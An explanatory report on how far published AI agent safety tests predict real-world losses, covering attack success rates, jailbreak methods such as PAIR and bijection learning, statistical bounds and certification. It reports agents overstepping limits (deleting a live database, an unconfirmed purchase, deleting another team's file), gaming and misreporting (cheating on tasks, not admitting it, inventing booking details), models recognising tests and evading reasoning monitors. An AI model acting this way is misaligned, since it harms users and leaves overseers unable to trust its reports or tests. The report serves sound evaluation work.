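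The rate also depends on how the test cases are generated. SafeAudit instructs its generator to discard patterns that a simple rule would block, and to write requests that imply someone has already done the checking. In the email environment, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 56.4% on SafeAudit's cases and 31.8% on cases that a model wrote without SafeAudit's step-by-step method. Neither figure estimates the share of an office's jobs that would go wrong.

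A case can also survive because the agent ignored a rule, even if the benchmark already covers that kind of failure. Chen, Yan and colleagues therefore had a model sort the surviving cases by how the mistake arose, at what point, and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the cases were new to the benchmark in at least one of these respects. This is good evidence that an agent can pass one of these benchmarks without facing many of the situations that would make it fail, but it doesn't give the wholesaler a number to apply to its own agent.

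### The same scenarios, built twice

Published scenarios still leave many decisions to whoever builds the test. The Singapore and Korean institutes each designed six of the 12 jobs in their joint test, and each then built its own version of all 12. They used the same criteria, the same judge model and the same three unnamed agent models, but each wrote its own harness and set up its own tools. In Korea's version, for example, the agent used a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's the agent and the simulated user took turns. Each institute ran every agent ten times on each job.

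The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Agent | Singapore's jobs, Singapore's build | Singapore's jobs, Korea's build | Korea's jobs, Singapore's build | Korea's jobs, Korea's build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points. The sixth, Model B on Singapore's jobs, differs by 23 points. Model B handled data safely in nearly every run in both builds, so almost all of that gap comes from how often it did the job correctly. The three agents rank in the same order in both builds on each set of jobs, so a buyer could rely on either build to choose the best of them, but not to predict how often that agent would succeed in a third harness.

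The separate scores for correctness and safety also differed greatly on some jobs. In one, a pushy customer whose delivery is late asks who the supplier is and what it charges. In all ten runs of Singapore's build, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion.

Baek and colleagues also counted how often a safety criterion did not apply because the agent had never reached the relevant step. For Model C on Korea's jobs, 2.5% of the criteria did not apply in Singapore's build, compared with 19.1% in Korea's. The model's safety score in Korea's build is therefore based on fewer chances to fail.

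The simulated user, another AI model, sometimes interfered with the test. In one flight-booking run, the agent said it couldn't find the confirmed reservation. The simulated user replied with an invented confirmation number and flight times, and the agent carried on with them. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user acted like an assistant and offered to help the agent with its task, though this didn't seem to affect the scores.

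### When two attack success rates can be compared

Two careful institutes can get different rates from shared scenarios, so rates from unrelated studies need even more caution. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They point out that attack studies often make comparisons similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which no medical study would do.

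One such study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established rival. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the new method and had a scoring model pick the most promising, but they generated only one reply with the rival. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show that the new method is better.

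Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 undisguised requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. With 50 replies per request and a setting that made the replies very random, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference means little. A new attack should be called stronger only if it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

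The same 160 requests also show how measurement validity can fail. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which is hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study reported a success rate of over 80% for this category against GPT-4, but many of those successes may be acceptable answers.

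A larger sample would reduce sampling error, but it would not fix either problem. Many researchers don't even report sampling error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### One attack, many settings

Many attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the style of the message, and a study may report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report the whole spread of success rates across settings. They ran two published attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on small open models with the same 100 harmful requests. PAIR rewrites its message after each refusal. Bijection learning teaches the model a simple code and sends the request in that code.

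| Attack and target | Settings | Best setting | Average setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues call the last column union coverage. A defender who looked only at the best setting on Llama 3.1 8B would think 83 of the 100 requests were safe, but 26 of those succeeded with at least one other setting. However, trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, so some of the extra successes may be luck. Comparing union coverage with the result of running the best setting 36 times would show how much the variety of settings contributes.

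They also propose a measure of how untypical the best setting is: the gap between the best and average rates, divided by the best rate. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B it is 0.80. This value depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. The best setting is one of six that share the same code. Among those six, the average rate is 65.7% and the measure falls to 0.19. An attacker who has tried the settings would not choose one at random, so the average is a poor measure of the risk he poses.

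The full results show, as the headline figure alone does not, that the "code" in those six settings leaves all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged. The model therefore receives the request in plain text after some worked examples, so the 81% seems to measure how readily Mistral-7B answers harmful requests more than how well the code hides them.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-built scenario can produce misleading results if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2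 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Counts like these may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already did this. He also reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so its reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it has noticed.

The effect of test recognition on the results depends on how the model behaves once it recognises a test. If an agent recognised 41.1% of test episodes and behaved perfectly in those, but acted unsafely in 5% of the others, its measured unsafe rate would be 2.9%. Its rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, would be 5%. If it recognised 95% of test episodes, the measured rate would fall to 0.25%.

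A tester who knew the share of recognised episodes could reverse this calculation, unless the observed rate was zero. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond the target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The zero could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of the test, or both. OpenAI has since added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

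Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse. In the Singapore and Korea test, agents rarely remarked that they were in a simulation, and only in the flight-booking job. One agent couldn't open the booking site, concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment", and decided to make up reservation details and add the flights to the calendar. Another got an error with the payment card and looked for a test payment button. These episodes show that recognizing a test can change an agent's behavior, but they don't show how often this happens.

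To measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a tester could run the same scenario in a crude version and a realistic one, and compare both the recognition rate and the rate of unsafe behaviour. Comparing the episodes in which the model recognised the test with the rest is less reliable, because a clumsy scenario is easier to recognise and may also be easier to pass. Baek and colleagues took some steps towards realism by disguising local web addresses and file paths and adjusting timestamps to fit the story, but they did not run a crude version for comparison.

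## What do test results say about the risk that remains in use?

A test gives the wholesaler a failure rate, but what it wants to know is how much the office agent is likely to cost it in a year. For each kind of harm, it can estimate that by multiplying four numbers:

expected yearly loss = exposures per year × chance of failure per exposure × chance that the safeguards miss the failure × loss per failure

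An exposure is an occasion when the agent could do that kind of harm. Suppose the wholesaler receives 100 fake invoices a year, for £2,000 each on average. The agent requests payment for 5% of them. These payments are above its £100 limit, so the clerk has to approve them, and he approves 20%. On average, the wholesaler would pay one fake invoice and lose £2,000 a year.

### Where the four numbers come from

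| Term | Value in the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 100 a year | The wholesaler's own records |
| Chance of failure per exposure | 5% | The unsafe tool-call rate per opportunity or, for attacks, the attack success rate |
| Chance that the safeguards miss it | 20% | A trial of the wholesaler's own approval process |
| Loss per failure | £2,000 | The wholesaler's accounts |

Published tests mostly inform the second term. Turns to jailbreak also informs it if the tester gives a survival curve, which shows how many conversations would go wrong within the number of messages a clerk might send. The number of turns also affects the third term if a monitor checks each message. Pass@k on hacking tasks informs the fourth term, because it shows how much damage an agent could do once someone has misused it, not how often the agent fails.

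It is easy to count a safeguard twice. If the tester counted only the forbidden calls that a harness carried out, the second term already includes the effect of the harness's permission checks. Multiplying by the share of forbidden calls that those checks miss would make the agent look safer than it is.

The number of risky exchanges a model has can matter more than anything a test measures. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots reply to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. But they estimated that Sol has about 46,000 such exchanges a month and Sonnet about 2,300, and they put the potential harm from Sol at about 14 times as high. The harm estimate is rough because the exchange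 counts come from survey data and platform shares, not logs.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs the agent through 300 independent risky situations and it never fails. Its true failure rate could be zero or somewhat higher. If the agent fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 300 runs 74% of the time. One that fails 1% of the time would pass them all 5% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time almost never would.

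Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the failure rate p that would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, which is the 95% upper bound. When there are no failures in more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs closely approximates this bound.

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound | What the bound allows at 100 exposures a day |
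|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nearly 10 failures a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | About 6 a day |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 1 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 1 every 10 days |
| 109,000 | 0.003% | About 1 a year |

So a firm whose agent meets 100 risky situations a day could see a perfect score on 300 runs and still have a failure every day. The score is also compatible with no failures at all.

The "95%" means that if many testers calculate bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds will be above the true rate. It doesn't mean that an agent with a clean result has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time, particularly if the buyer heard about the agent because of that result. If 20 sellers each offer an agent that fails 1% of the time, and each runs 300 tests, on average one of them will get a clean result and will probably advertise it.

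When a test finds failures, the estimated failure rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the range between them is the confidence interval. An agent that fails 30 of 300 independent runs has an observed failure rate of 10% and a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

These calculations treat every run as new evidence. But many testers write a few scenarios and repeat them, so 300 runs may be 30 scenarios run ten times each. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, nine of the ten runs add no information. The tester then has only 30 observations, and the upper bound after a test with no failures is 9.5% instead of 1%. At 100 exposures a day, that bound allows nearly ten failures a day.

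Statisticians call this clustering, meaning that results within a group resemble one another. Real agents usually fall between the two extremes. With m runs per scenario, a common approximation is

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. With a ρ of 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 107 independent ones, and the bound is 2.8%.

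Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every run has the same result whatever ρ is. They have to estimate it from a similar test that had failures, or use the cautious figure of 9.5%.

Clustering also widens the interval when there are failures. Suppose the 30 failures in 300 runs all came from three scenarios that the agent failed in all ten runs. The observed rate is still 10%, but the interval based on 3 failures in 30 scenarios runs from about 2% to 27%.

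Clustering matters here because the 30 scenarios represent a much larger set of situations. If an agent did only 30 fixed jobs, equally often, and the tester ran each one ten times, the 1% bound would be correct for its average failure rate. Repeats also reveal failures that happen only some of the time. But for an agent that reads whatever strangers send, the tester usually learns more from a new scenario than from another run of an old one.

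### Rare and expensive failures

Multiplying the four terms gives an average loss, but two agents with the same average can lose very different amounts in a given year. Suppose agent A loses £86 in one exposure out of 100, and agent B loses £86,000 in one out of 100,000. Both lose 86p per exposure on average. At 100 exposures a day, A costs about £31,000 a year, in small amounts that the wholesaler can plan for. B costs nothing in about 69% of years and at least £86,000 in the others.

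A test of 300 runs would almost certainly make B look safer than A, which is the wrong ranking for a firm that can't survive the larger loss. A would fail at least once in 95% of such tests, while B would have no failures in 99.7% of them.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from a Princeton University project, measures how often agents break rules separately from how serious the violations are. The researchers planned five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench, out of 50, that an earlier check had found free of errors. GPT-4o then looked for violations such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

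Compliance is the share of episodes without a violation. If an episode has violations, the worst one gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the harm score is 1 minus the average weight across those episodes. A high harm score is therefore good. The combined safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 had a compliance of 0.949 and a harm score of 0.375. This means it broke a rule in 5.1% of episodes, with an average severity of 0.625, which gives a safety score of 0.968. The next table shows four of the 13 agents in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, with the harm score converted back to average severity.

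| Safety rank | Episodes with a violation | Average severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 14% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The third-ranked agent rarely broke a rule, but its violations were the most severe of any agent on the list, which its safety score of 0.98 does not reflect. This evidence is thin, because with 26 tasks and five runs of each, the agent's 3% violation rate is about four episodes and the top agent's 1% is about one. Measured compliance also depends on the choice of tasks. It ranged from 67% to 99% on the checked tasks, and from 59% to 95% in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes the faulty ones.

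The weights also compress the differences between harms. GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the score to a weight. The model's instructions put a wrong output at 1.5 to 3 and exposing personal data at 6 to 8, which become weights of 0.25 and 0.5. A leaked customer record therefore counts only twice as much as a wrong answer. The wholesaler would do better to keep the violation rates and replace the weights with its own estimates of each harm in pounds.

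The Princeton researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average score. Most safety tests don't record how severe a failure is. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

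Even a calculation that includes severity can understate rare losses. Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly copyright liability of a chat service running GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, with about 3.65 million queries a year. They assumed that about 1% of queries are relevant jailbreak attempts, that 0.6% of those succeed, that 0.2% of successes lead to a lawsuit or payment, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplied together, these figures give about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. They present this only as an order-of-magnitude illustration and say nobody has a reliable figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright.

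The $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. An expected loss needs the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull upwards. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, their ordinary average is about $400,000. The expected liability would then be nearly $180,000 a year, about 13 times the estimate based on $31,591. The service would pay no award in most years, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

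### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to show

Few testers can do 109,000 runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. A query that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful reply. One run of that query would almost certainly look safe, but the 0.1% is useful evidence about how likely other queries are to get a harmful reply.

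Jones and colleagues rank the test queries by their chance of causing a failure and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. They found that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest chance by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a 4.6% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 13% chance. To make such predictions, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

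Most of the researchers' tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they erred more often on the side of caution. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is still a large error for a firm setting a budget, because an estimated loss of £2,000 could turn out to be anything from £200 to £20,000.

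Many of these results used a shortcut, measuring only the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would get such a reply more than half of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so it isn't clear how accurate the method would be on current ones.

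Jones and colleagues also found that a deployment can be risky even if no single query is, because small chances add up over many queries.

A clean test also can't show that the failure rate is above zero, even when it is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes steering the model's choice of words towards harmful replies, then calculating a rigorous lower bound on how often they would occur without the steering. A lower bound above zero would prove that a problem exists, but the wholesaler still wouldn't know how large the problem could be.

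Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that each kind of query will make up the same share of queries in use as in the test. Their method extrapolates to larger numbers of queries but doesn't cover new kinds. The researchers suggest that developers could draw the test queries from past use or a small trial, which seems reasonable for everyday mistakes.

### Guarantees about conversations

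Another approach, C3LLM, produces a confidence interval for whole conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. C3LLM works in four steps.

1. For each harmful goal, AI models write 100 related but less harmful questions. There were 68 goals in the main tests, 28 about chemical and biological weapons or substances and 40 about cybercrime.
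2. A program links questions that are similar but not nearly identical, which produces a kind of map.
3. The program draws 50 random conversations from the map according to a fixed rule. One rule picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak message. Another follows the links from question to question. A third usually moves closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.
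4. GPT-4o judges the replies, and the researchers calculate a 95% interval for the chance that a conversation drawn this way contains a catastrophic reply.

The table gives the median limits across the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Moves that depend on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
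| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

Fifty random conversations are enough to estimate how often a model fails, even when the map contains billions, because the width of the interval depends on the size of the sample, not the size of the map. If a model fails in 40 of the 50, it almost certainly fails in a large share of the rest.

The method is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Nova Premier had 0 failures in 50 conversations, which gives an interval of 0% to 7.1%. The upper limit is higher than the one-sided bound of 5.8% for 50 clean runs because a two-sided interval allows for errors in both directions. A certificate that allows a catastrophic reply in 7% of conversations offers little assurance of safety. With 300 conversations per goal and no failures, the upper limit would fall to 1.2%.

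Wang and colleagues rightly say that their result gives a guarantee that fixed test sets can't, but the guarantee covers only conversations drawn from the same map by the same rule. It applies to future users only if they choose their questions as the program does. Even the rule that reacts to refusals does so in a way the researchers fixed in advance, using questions that other models had already written. Claude Sonnet 4's whole interval changes from one column to the next, which shows how much the result depends on the rule.

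### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Someone attacking the wholesaler will choose their emails rather than draw them at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always makes the agent forward the customer list, and the others never do. A tester who tries 300 random wordings will see no failures 97% of the time, but an attacker who has found a wording that works will succeed every time.

This is why a bound or forecast from random sampling can be correct and still not apply to attacks. An attacker can search systematically, learn from refusals and share what works. A larger sample helps only a little, since a tester who tried 3,000 wordings would still miss the dangerous one 74% of the time.

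Attackers also change the number of exposures, because they send more emails once an attack works. Suppose that in half of all months 10 attacks arrive and none work, while in the other half 1,000 arrive and 20% work. The true average is 100 successes a month, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate gives about 51. The four terms can be multiplied only if all are measured under the same conditions, so the wholesaler would need one estimate for quiet months and another for busy ones.

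Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. The margin is sensible, but the rate isn't always a lower bound. A test made up of attacks can produce a failure rate far higher than the same system would have in an office where almost every email is legitimate. That rate may still understate the risk from a skilled attacker.

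For deliberate attacks, the wholesaler is better off assuming that one will eventually work and asking what it would lose, because it can limit losses without predicting the inputs. If the harness blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £500, and the attacker can't get around the limit, he can take at most £500 a day, however easily he fools the model. No such limit exists for a customer list, which the agent can leak in a single email.

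### Safeguards that fail together

For the third term, as with two layers of protection against planted instructions, the wholesaler can multiply the error rates of the agent and the clerk only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each accepts 10% of the same set of fake invoices when tested separately. Multiplying the rates would suggest that 1% of the fakes get past both.

But some fakes are better than others. Suppose a tenth of them are expert forgeries that fool the agent and the clerk 82% of the time each, and the rest are crude and fool each of them 2% of the time. Each still misses 10% of all fakes, but 6.8% now get past both, nearly seven times the first estimate, even though neither influences the other. An attacker who sent only expert forgeries would get 67% of them past both.

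The calculation should use the clerk's error rate on the fakes that the agent has already accepted, which here is 68%, not 10%. To measure this rate, the tester has to show the clerk those fakes, ideally with the message that the agent would send. A message such as "Checked against the supplier's record" might make the clerk less careful and raise the rate further. Similarly, a filter built on the same model as the agent may fail on the same emails.

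Without such a test, the wholesaler can cautiously assume that the same 10% of fakes get past both. It would need evidence that the mistakes are unrelated before assuming only 1% do.

Yu and colleagues similarly point out that most AI benchmarks report a single frequency, whereas a probability in safety engineering is supposed to include uncertainty and the connections between different kinds of failure. They also discuss Dobbe's objection that calculations like these may be wrong for AI altogether, because accidents come from interactions between people, organisations and software instead of from parts that fail at random. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem. Engineers in those fields use the estimates to compare sizes of risk and find the main causes, and don't rely on them alone. That seems right, and it is a good reason for the wholesaler to care more about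 which term dominates than about the exact number of pounds.

### Do test scores predict incidents?

Published evidence linking agents' test scores to real incidents is scarce. Most work published in 2025 and 2026 explains why the link might be weak but doesn't measure it. If agents with better scores were known to cause fewer incidents, a buyer could skip the calculation and rely on past experience, as car insurers do.

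*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* comes fairly close to connecting test results with risk in use by matching three real failures to its measures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers conclude that their tests could have identified each weakness before release. For example, testing whether an agent asks for confirmation before spending money might well have exposed Operator's problem.

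That is plausible, but the researchers matched their measures to the incidents afterwards. They did not run their tests on those three systems beforehand or show that systems with good scores had fewer incidents. With twelve measures to choose from, at least one would probably fit any given failure. A fair test would score systems first and then count their incidents.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers from universities and industry. They found a gap between how useful people think safety benchmarks are and how useful they are for evaluating deployed systems. The developers said that it is hard to get people to agree on what counts as unsafe, and that it is unclear how to make results hold outside the test. Five interviews can't show how common these views are, but the doubts carry some weight because benchmark developers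 have some reason to defend benchmarks.

A score also has to be stable to predict much. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks by mixing their prompts and scoring methods. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did, and models in the middle of the ranking changed places. When scoring methods rank the models differently, at most one of the rankings can match the order of real incident rates. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article, uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating a narrow test result as evidence of broader safety. It recommends a structured argument about the whole deployed system instead of a score alone.

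A proper study would be difficult even for a large company. Suppose one agent causes a serious incident in one job out of 10,000, and another in two out of 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need more than 200,000 jobs by each agent, with about 70 incidents between them. They would also need to know how many jobs each agent did, which news reports of incidents rarely include. The agents would also have to do similar work under similar safeguards. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly reflect differences between the firms that use them.

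The wholesaler will never have 200,000 jobs to compare, but it can check its own estimate. If it expects the agent to request payment of five fake invoices a year and the clerk finds five in the first month, at least one of its numbers is wrong. If the clerk finds none in the first month, the wholesaler learns very little, because five a year is fewer than one every two months.

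## What do developers and testers publish, and what should a buyer ask for?

Often, nobody has published a failure rate for the particular agent a buyer is considering. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the public information available on 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. The team found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card that covered the agent and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

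Business agents disclosed the least safety information. The team looked for eight kinds per product and found nothing for 66% of the entries for business agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. Sellers of business agents tend to cite compliance certificates such as SOC 2, which concerns how a company protects data. HubSpot's Breeze agents had such certificates, and an outside firm had tried to break into the product, but HubSpot didn't publish the method or the results. The wholesaler couldn't tell from this how often a Breeze agent would pay a fake invoice.

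These figures are almost a year old. A product with no published results may still have been tested. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and developers' corrections, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A seller may therefore have unpublished results that it will share with a customer who asks.

Even a full system card wouldn't cover the agent as the customer sets it up. Nearly all of the 30 products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and with many business products the customer chooses the tools, triggers and approval rules. The wholesaler can't inspect the model, and the company that trained it has never seen the wholesaler's payment tool. Nobody else can have tested the finished agent, because it doesn't exist until the wholesaler sets it up.

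### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The EU's AI Act binds developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU. Those with the most capable models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents to the authorities. All these developers, with some exceptions for open models, must also give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and can't do. The seller of an office agent may therefore have information about the model that the wholesaler can't find online.

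The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each one, including how they evaluated it. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The Act's testing duties for these models and the matching part of the code mainly cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, and neither sets a maximum unsafe tool-call rate for an office agent.

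In the US, guidance from the standards institute NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, is voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to measure and document the risks of their systems but doesn't prescribe a particular test or score. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not releasing this framework publicly. Buyers therefore can't use it to check a seller's claims.

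### What a certificate covers

AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to what the wholesaler needs. It requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. The tests must cover unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The standard calls this requirement mandatory, but only for companies that want the certificate. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists similar quarterly tests for made-up answers and for replies outside the agent's job.

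Certificates became easier to find during 2026. In July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, began letting certified companies show an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October the AICPA, the American accountants' body, joined AIUC in offering a certification that covers the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

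A trustmark shows that a product passed, but two products with the same mark can have very different failure rates, so the wholesaler should ask for the audit report behind it. The report runs to about 100 pages and draws on thousands of simulated attacks, a review of the technical controls, and the company's policies, according to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman. The notes also include an estimate that the report cuts exchanges over buyers' questionnaires by about 70%, but that figure comes from people who sell the certificate and the audit.

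### Who tested, and who paid

"Independently tested" can mean that outsiders only checked the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm whether a developer's tests support its conclusions from those that use independent methods. A confirmatory review might show that the developer counted its failures correctly but miss an attack the developer never tried.

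A tester's financial independence is harder to establish. Transluce, a non-profit tester, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, but none from developers as organisations. It publishes the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a tester. He is right that disclosure doesn't remove these incentives, but they don't show that any tester has given in to them.

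A security company can have the opposite incentive, because it gains customers when agents look unsafe. PromptArmor, for example, promotes its benchmark *FrontierBreach* by citing its leading attack success rates against models from every provider.

Government testers have less commercial interest in the results, but they rarely test the product a small firm is buying. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. This result is a useful warning about the strongest models in general, but it doesn't give the wholesaler a rate for its own agent.

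### A close look at one ranking

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

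The table shows eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario is worth 4 percentage points. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as Fable 5.2's score. Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario. The gap between the two models is smaller than the weight of one scenario, and a different choice of scenarios could reverse their order. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which is wide because there are so few scenarios.

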